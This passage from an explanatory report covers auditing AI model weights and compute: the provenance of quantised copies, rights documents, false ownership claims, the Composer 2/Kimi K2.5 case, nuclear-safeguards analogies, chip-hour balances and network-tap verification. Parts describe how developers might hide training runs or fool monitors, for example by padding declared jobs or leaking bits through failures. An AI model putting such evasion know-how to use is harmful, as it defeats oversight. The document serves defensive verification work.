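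People often run a different file from the one the developer signed. To fit a model on a smaller computer, they use a quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to about 4 would shrink a 200-gigabyte file to about 60 gigabytes. The smaller file has a different hash and is usually made by a third party.

That third party can sign the copy, but its signature doesn't show that the copy came from the original weights. A verifier could check this by quantising the original again and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of quantised models on Hugging Face and found that none recorded enough information to do this. All omitted details of the software build that made the copy, partly because the file format has no field for them.

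Quantised copies of model weights are often reproducible. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight such files from four collections whose publishers had disclosed more than most. Once they had worked out the missing build setting and, for some models, how the publisher had treated each block of weights, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on one common type of processor. Publishers could therefore make copies much easier to reproduce by recording a few more settings. An exact match would still not show that the original weights were safe or that the publisher had a right to distribute them.

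### The papers that carry the rights

Legal rights to weights come from documents, and the seller of a model may need several.

| Document | What it does | What an auditor should check |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Lets someone use, copy or modify the model, while the owner keeps it | Whether it covers this version and allows resale, and whether it ends if the licensee changes owner |
| Assignment | Transfers ownership of the rights it lists | Whether the person giving the rights owned them |
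| Sale contract | Sets the price, the obligations and the conditions | Whether the buyer has paid and the sale needs a separate assignment |
| Board approval | Shows that the company authorised the deal | Whether it predates the signature and covers these terms |

The chain of rights has to start with the people who made the model. If a contractor wrote part of the training code, the company needs an assignment or licence from the contractor before it can sell that code. If the company started from someone else's weights, it can pass on only what the licence for those weights allows. An auditor should read the documents in order, from the first owner to the present one, and look for any step where someone transferred more rights than they held.

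Sometimes the licence text is missing. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found no licence file for 93.4 per cent of the 6,664 models it checked. A label such as "MIT" on a model's web page indicates which licence the uploader had in mind, but the full terms and copyright notice may be absent.

The auditor then has to connect the documents to a particular file. A contract for "the company's 100-billion-weight model" could describe the finished model, a late checkpoint or a fine-tuned version. The simplest solution is for the parties to attach a manifest of the file hashes to the contract. If the contract has no hashes, the next best evidence is a transfer log or delivery email that lists them and is dated to the transfer.

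Access logs show which accounts have read or copied the file since the sale. The auditor should get the logs from the storage provider where possible, and compare the accounts with the people the contract allows to use the model. The auditor also needs a list of everyone who holds a decryption key. If a former employee of the seller can still open the buyer's copy, they have technical control of the weights without any right to them.

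The holder of a company's signing key can issue statements in the company's name but may be unable to open the weights, which requires a decryption key. After a sale, the buyer should take over or replace the decryption keys. It should sign the model with its own signing key rather than take the seller's, which the seller may still need for its other models.

### Why holding the file does not prove ownership

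Possession of model weights is very weak evidence of ownership, because the owner, a licensee, the cloud provider and a thief can all produce the same file with the same hash. Possession of a server is some evidence of ownership, since only one party can have it.

Training logs and checkpoints are better evidence because a thief may not have them, but they show only who trained the model, and that company may no longer own it. After the October sale, the buyer would own the model, but the invented company would still have the most convincing evidence of having made it. The buyer should therefore get copies of the training records and a signed assignment, in case the seller later disputes the sale.

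Some researchers have tried to settle ownership by testing a model's behaviour, much as Stemma does. The accuser gives a judge test inputs to which its own model gives unusual answers, and the judge checks whether the suspect's model gives the same answers. The accuser may have planted these answers during training, which is called watermarking, or found them afterwards, which is called fingerprinting.

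These tests are mostly designed to catch thieves, and a dishonest accuser can exploit them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* that an accuser can prepare inputs that mislead many independently trained models in the same way. The judge would then see an innocent model give the answers expected of a stolen one.

The researchers tried false claims against six ownership tests for image models. When the judge used a moderate threshold for a match, the claims succeeded against all six. One target was Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, and the researchers knew nothing about its design. In five of the tests, the service gave the accuser's expected answer for about 68 per cent of the images, above the highest moderate threshold of 55.5 per cent. With the strictest threshold, the false claims failed against only one of the six tests,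 and not on every dataset. The accuser needed data similar to the suspect's training data, so the attack may be harder against models trained on rare or private material. The experiments did not cover language models.

An ownership claim is stronger if the accuser registered it before the dispute by timestamping a commitment to its own identity, model and test inputs. If the timestamp is earlier than the suspect's model, the accuser cannot have designed the inputs by experimenting on that model. Timestamps also help when both sides claim the same weights, provided the owner registered them before the theft.

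An early timestamp is not enough to rule out a false claim, however. Liu and colleagues assumed that the accuser had one, and their false claims still worked because the accuser's inputs misled models created later. They suggest that the judge also test the inputs on several models known to be independent, and reject the claim if those appear stolen too. For fingerprints, the judge could generate the inputs instead of accepting the accuser's.

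In 2023, Liu and colleagues knew of no model that had been timestamped. Developers who now sign their models through Sigstore's public log also get a dated record of each model's hash.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026, Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2. The announcement did not mention that Cursor had built the model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, users noticed references to Kimi and asked for an explanation.

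Both companies then confirmed the connection. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement of 20 March in which Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation. Dataconomy quotes Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger as calling the omission "a miss". Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published the same month, names Kimi K2.5 as the base and describes two further stages of training, first mainly on code and then by reinforcement learning.

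Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the compute used to train Composer 2 went into Moonshot's base model. If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot, or nine times the threshold at which the EU treats a company that modifies a model as a provider. Composer 2 would still fail South Korea's test for a model built from scratch. Checking Robinson's figure would require training records from both companies.

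Whether Cursor had the right to use Kimi is a separate question. *Cursor’s Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained*, a less reliable source, reports that the model's public licence requires attribution above a revenue threshold. It says Cursor far exceeded that threshold, with reported revenue of about $167 million a month, and that Moonshot employees first alleged a violation and then deleted their posts. If Cursor had relied on the public licence alone, it would apparently have had to credit Kimi.

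Moonshot gave another explanation, stating that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, as part of an "authorized commercial partnership". A private agreement can set different terms from a public licence. Moonshot's confirmation is good evidence that Cursor had permission, because Moonshot would have had reason to complain if Cursor did not.

The statement did not give the agreement's date or terms, and it is unclear which companies signed it. Dataconomy describes the partnership as one with Fireworks. An auditor would want to see Moonshot's agreement with Fireworks and Fireworks' agreement with Cursor. The auditor would check whether the first allowed Fireworks to let its customers modify the model, whether either waived attribution, and whether both were in force when Cursor began training.

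The auditor should also compare the hashes of the weights Cursor started from with those of the files Moonshot published. Moonshot said that Fireworks hosted both the reinforcement learning and the inference, so Fireworks may also hold copies of the modified weights. Its contract with Cursor would need to specify who owns those copies and what happens to them when the partnership ends.

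## Finding training runs and hardware that no record mentions

Contracts, hashes and access logs help auditors only with models and machines they already know about. A company could hand over accurate records of every model it has declared and say nothing about another model or the building where it trained that model.

Checking that records are complete is harder than checking that they are correct, because an undeclared run has no record to check. The auditor has to start from a total that the company does not control, such as the number of chips its suppliers delivered, subtract everything declared, and find out what happened to the rest. Nuclear inspectors have long worked this way, and in the early 1990s they found gaps in the accounts of North Korea and South Africa.

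### North Korea's 1992 declaration

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the declarations. North Korea submitted its first declaration in May 1992. It claimed to have separated about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for a bomb, from a few damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990 (Albright, 1994, *North Korean Plutonium Production*).

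Inspectors took samples of the plutonium, the waste and the residue inside the sealed boxes where technicians had handled the purified metal. Separation removes americium from plutonium, but one form of plutonium slowly decays into more americium, so the amount in a sample indicates how long ago the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. If the plutonium and the waste had come from the same rods, they should have contained the same mix of plutonium isotopes, but the mixes differed.

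The samples suggested that the declaration left out some plutonium, but did not show how much. According to Albright, the inspectors considered two scenarios. Extra fuel from a small research reactor would have yielded a few tens of grams at most, while fuel from a larger reactor could have yielded several kilograms. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) could not rule out additional plutonium, whether "grams or kilograms".

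North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how the reactor had irradiated the fuel. According to Albright, some officials thought this might explain a few of the discrepancies, but not the measurements from the sealed boxes. North Korea supplied few operating records and refused access to two suspected waste sites. In April 1993 the IAEA's board found that North Korea had not complied with its agreement and that the agency was "not able to verify" that no material had gone into weapons, though the board did not find that any had.

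### South Africa's production records

South Africa's accounts also had a gap, but the inspectors there had much better records. The country signed its agreement with the IAEA in September 1991. The IAEA's team checked whether its declaration was complete by calculating balances for uranium-235, the isotope that makes enriched uranium useful. The amount that enters a plant should equal the amount in its products, stocks and waste.

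In *Estimating HEU Production in South Africa*, an interview recorded by the American national laboratory PNNL, a participant says that a material balance was impossible for highly enriched uranium because almost all the material was in the leftover uranium, which the South Africans had hauled away as worthless. The inspectors instead used 15 years of detailed operating records to work out how much the plant could have produced.

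In 1993 the IAEA concluded that this amount was consistent with the declaration. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, the figures agreed because previously unreported material from South Africa's weapons programme had been included. An apparent discrepancy at a second plant, which made low-enriched uranium, remained unresolved.

In another PNNL interview, a participant recalls that, to check the old records, the IAEA gave samples of the paper and ink to the FBI and agencies in other countries, which independently arrived at the same dates. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995) explain in *Nuclear verification in South Africa* that checking the records also required wide access to closed plants. A gap in a balance therefore gives inspectors a reason to ask for records and access, and whether they can explain the gap depends largely on getting them.

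### A chip-hour balance

Chips can be accounted for in the same way, because each one supplies 24 chip hours a day whether or not anyone uses it. For example, a developer might declare a data centre with 10,000 H100s and report how it used them over 90 days.

| Entry | Chip hours |
|---|---|
| Available (10,000 × 90 × 24) | 21.6 million |
| Declared training | 12.0 million |
| Declared serving of customers | 6.5 million |
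| Declared idle time | 2.0 million |
| Unaccounted for | 1.1 million (5%) |

At 40 per cent utilisation, the missing hours could supply about 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. This is less than a sixth of the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, but enough to train a model with 70 billion weights on 3.7 trillion tokens. It also exceeds the parameter method's estimate for the main training run of Solar Open 2. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same 5 per cent of missing hours could supply 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is above the threshold.

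Before suspecting a hidden run, the auditor should check how accurate each entry is. The total is the easiest to measure. Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the units that power the servers, with seals and cameras to reveal tampering.

The training entry is harder to confirm because any hours calculated from the declared number of operations depend on the utilisation. At 40 per cent utilisation, the declared training needs 12.0 million hours. At 44 per cent it needs 10.9 million, which doubles the gap, and at 36.6 per cent it needs 13.1 million, which closes the gap. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, hardware and software, so the auditor needs measurements from similar jobs on similar machines.

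Legitimate downtime adds further uncertainty, because chips stand idle during repairs, after crashes and between jobs, and engineers may record this only roughly. If, for example, the standard errors are 0.2 million hours for the total, 0.6 million for training, 0.65 million for serving and 0.4 million for idle time, and the errors are independent, they combine to about 1.0 million hours. An honest developer would then show a gap of 1.1 million hours or more about 13 per cent of the time.

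Repeating the balance each quarter makes a real gap easier to detect. If the same gap appears in four successive quarters, it adds up to 4.4 million hours, while the combined error only doubles to 2.0 million. An honest developer would show a total gap that large about 1 per cent of the time. But this assumes that the errors vary from quarter to quarter. An auditor who uses the same wrong utilisation figure each quarter will keep finding the same false gap.

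A dishonest developer could avoid leaving a gap by adding the 1.1 million hours to the serving entry. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might claim to have run the same job more often than it did, or submit code containing calculations that its chips never performed. The auditor therefore has to test the declared jobs before subtracting them. For example, the auditor could compare each job's pattern of power use with the one expected for that kind of work, though a developer might learn to imitate the expected pattern.

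### Looking for unknown customers and clusters

A balance covers only the sites on the auditor's list. The table compares ways to find other sites, identify their users, and detect hidden work at known sites. Only the network-tap proposal includes a cost target, so the other cost ratings are rough judgements.

| Method | Readiness | Cost | Intrusiveness | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer identification | Banks already make similar checks | Low | Moderate: reveals owners and purposes | Customers can use shell companies or foreign providers |
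| Register of large clusters | Needs a legal duty but little new technology | Low | Low to moderate: reveals owners and locations | Owners of secret clusters will not register |
| Power and satellite data | Available now | Moderate | Low for public images, high for covert monitoring | Shows a large site but not what it computes |
| Whistleblowers | Ready | Low, apart from rewards | Moderate: staff discuss secret work | Loyal staff may stay silent |
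| Network taps | Working draft | Target below 10%, ideally below 1%, of the monitored hardware's cost | High: devices inside the data centre | Unproven, and covers only known sites |

Identifying customers might have exposed the invented company's 3,000 undisclosed chips. Erben and colleagues suggest that providers identify every customer that uses more than a set amount of computing, and find out its corporate structure, its owners and what it wants the chips for. A US executive order of 2023 required cloud companies to identify foreign customers training highly capable models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The export rule of November 2026 brings back some customer checks, at foreign data centres.

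A customer could try to hide a training run by splitting its order for computing power among four shell companies. If the chips have to work together, the provider may notice heavy traffic between supposedly unrelated accounts. Splitting the work among several providers would hide the run better, but the slower connections between them would make training harder.

Erben and colleagues propose a register of clusters instead of customers, compiled from companies' public statements, owners' reports and chip sellers' records of large sales. The sellers' records matter because someone hiding a cluster will not report it, although diverted servers would appear under the wrong buyer. The 2023 order set the reporting threshold at 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak, so the 10,000-chip site above would have been far too small to report.

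Power data could help to find such a site. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, it would draw about 14 megawatts, which the electricity company would know about. The missing 1.1 million chip-hours are equivalent to about 510 chips running throughout the 90 days. Those chips would draw about 0.7 megawatts, which could easily fall within the normal variation in the site's power use.

Satellite images can show inspectors where to look. Albright reports that early photographs of North Korea's Yongbyon complex showed a two-storey building linked by trenches to the plutonium plant, and that later ones showed earth covering the lower storey. Inspectors who visited saw only a one-storey building and, without access to any basement, could not confirm that it held waste. North Korea also objected that the IAEA was relying on information from a third party. AI companies and their governments might raise the same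 objection. Erben and colleagues suggest that monitoring without consent may be best kept as a last resort for high-risk actors suspected of persistent false reporting.

Employees may know about a hidden run that leaves no visible trace outside the building. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people, and that suppliers, construction workers and finance staff may also know about an undeclared cluster. If 200 people know and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, there is an 87 per cent chance that someone will. If only 20 know, the chance is 18 per cent. A company can reduce the risk of exposure by telling fewer people. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, which members of a close-knit team will not do.

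Baker and colleagues propose showing employees the declarations that concern their own work. A technician who remembers that the chips were busy in August may notice that the company declared them idle. They also propose that all relevant staff make regular visits of equal length to an office that the checker secures, so that a visit does not identify a whistleblower. Paying rewards only for allegations that someone can independently confirm would discourage false ones. Erben and colleagues note that EU whistleblower protections already apply to breaches of the AI Act.

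### Network taps

Hidden work at a declared site might also show up in its network traffic. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system for rival governments that do not trust each other's chips. It is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, and would work as follows:

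1. A simple device on the cable that leaves a group of AI servers copies the traffic, hashes it in batches and sends only the hashes to the checker.
2. The company keeps the traffic, or whatever it needs to reproduce it, and lists which hashes belong to which job.
3. The checker later picks some hashes at random, and the company loads the data behind them onto isolated computers in its own data centre.
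4. Those computers confirm that the data match the hashes, re-run the job and check it against the agreed rules.
5. They release a short verdict only if the machines trusted by the company, the checker and a third party all agree.

An undeclared training run would have to bring in data and, at some point, send out weights. The hashes would commit the company to a record of that traffic, so the company would need a false explanation that held up when the computation was re-run. Random checks could still miss a single file of weights among 90 days of traffic. Monitoring training more closely would require either a boundary around the entire training cluster or taps on the connections between chips, which carry far more data. Engineers are still testing whether they can tap these faster connections.

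Cankaya wants the re-runs to match exactly, because a tolerated mismatch would give the company room to hide data in its outputs. Forcing chips to add in a fixed order slowed training in tests by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, so Cankaya proposes recording what determines the rounding instead: the type of chip, the exact weights, the software, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed together. While a model is serving customers, only the number of requests normally changes from step to step.

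The checker's software could then imitate the original chip's rounding on other hardware. This shifts much of the work from the company to the checker, who would re-run only a small sample. Cankaya has demonstrated it on a model with 4 billion weights but has not optimised the software, and it is still unclear how much delay a checker could accept.

Confidentiality is a harder problem. Only hashes and verdicts should leave the building, but the isolated computers would handle weights and customers' messages, and the checker would control one of them. Cankaya acknowledges that leaking even a few bits could matter, and that a malicious machine could send one bit by failing on purpose. The proposed defences are to give the company a copy of everything the checker's devices send, pass those transmissions through equipment that removes hidden signals, and agree on a limit for faults. These precautions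 are reasonable, but the complete design still needs engineering tests and attempts to break it.

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for the checker's machine. Cankaya estimates from published proving speeds that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 requests a day for a model with 13 billion weights. If every proof passed, the checker could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of that day's requests broke the rules. However, these proofs cannot yet replace exact re-runs, because they have difficulty with rounding.

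Cankaya also describes a test that could help check the 2.0 million idle hours in the balance. The checker fills a machine's memory with random data, which leaves no room for a model, and then asks for pieces of the data at short notice. The test takes tens of minutes for working memory and hours for storage drives, which would disrupt busy machines much more than idle ones.

### When a log is missing

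An auditor who finds 12 days missing from a training log should first establish whether the company had to keep them. Retention periods can be very short. Until May 2026, according to Cankaya, federal civilian agencies at the highest level of security logging were to keep full copies of network traffic for 72 hours under US guidance. The AI laws described earlier do not specifically require developers to keep training logs. A gap that fits a written deletion schedule, adopted before anyone asked questions, is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing, but the auditor still lacks the missing part of the log. The South African inspectors could check completeness only because, according to the PNNL interview, the plant's operators "hadn't followed the rules" and had kept 15 years of records.

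Accidental data loss tends to leave other traces. A failed drive usually destroys unrelated files too, and somebody reports the fault and orders a replacement. A 12-day gap in one log is more suspicious if everything else on the drive survives. The auditor can also look for other evidence from those days, such as the cloud bill, the power readings and the checkpoints on either side of the gap. If the company still has the data and code, the auditor can re-run part of the training from the missing period.

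A court may draw an adverse inference, assuming that a missing record would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits this for electronic records. A judge can tell the jury to presume that a lost record was unfavourable only if the party that lost it intended to deprive the other side of it. If the party was only careless, the judge can still order milder remedies when the loss harmed the other side's case.

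An auditor needs less proof to keep investigating than a court needs to rule against a company. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a company is hiding a training run, then finds that a log is missing. If 10 per cent of honest companies would be missing that log, compared with 60 per cent of companies hiding a run, its absence raises the chance to 24 per cent. This justifies more questions, but the company is still probably honest.

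Refusing to hand over a record that exists is more serious than losing one. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could treat refusal as a violation, or presume that it conceals one. In Cankaya's system, a company that cannot produce the data behind a hash fails the check outright, because it had agreed to keep them. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for common faults and agree in advance how to investigate them, since a failed check could mean either cheating or a malfunction. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest starting with requests for clarification and moving on to focused investigations, more intrusive checks, temporary shutdowns and partial penalties.

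If these steps do not settle the matter, the auditor can follow the IAEA's example and report that it could not verify the declaration, without claiming to know what is missing. The auditor should report any refusal to cooperate as a separate finding.

Delay can make a gap in the records permanent. In 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor so quickly that the IAEA lost the chance to select fuel rods from known positions, which would have helped show whether the original fuel was still there. Four years later GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, reported that North Korea was still keeping inspectors from safeguarding its liquid waste tanks, where removing or altering the waste could destroy evidence of past production. Checkpoints and logs are much easier to delete, so an auditor who finds a gap should immediately ask the company and its cloud provider, in writing, to suspend all routine deletion.
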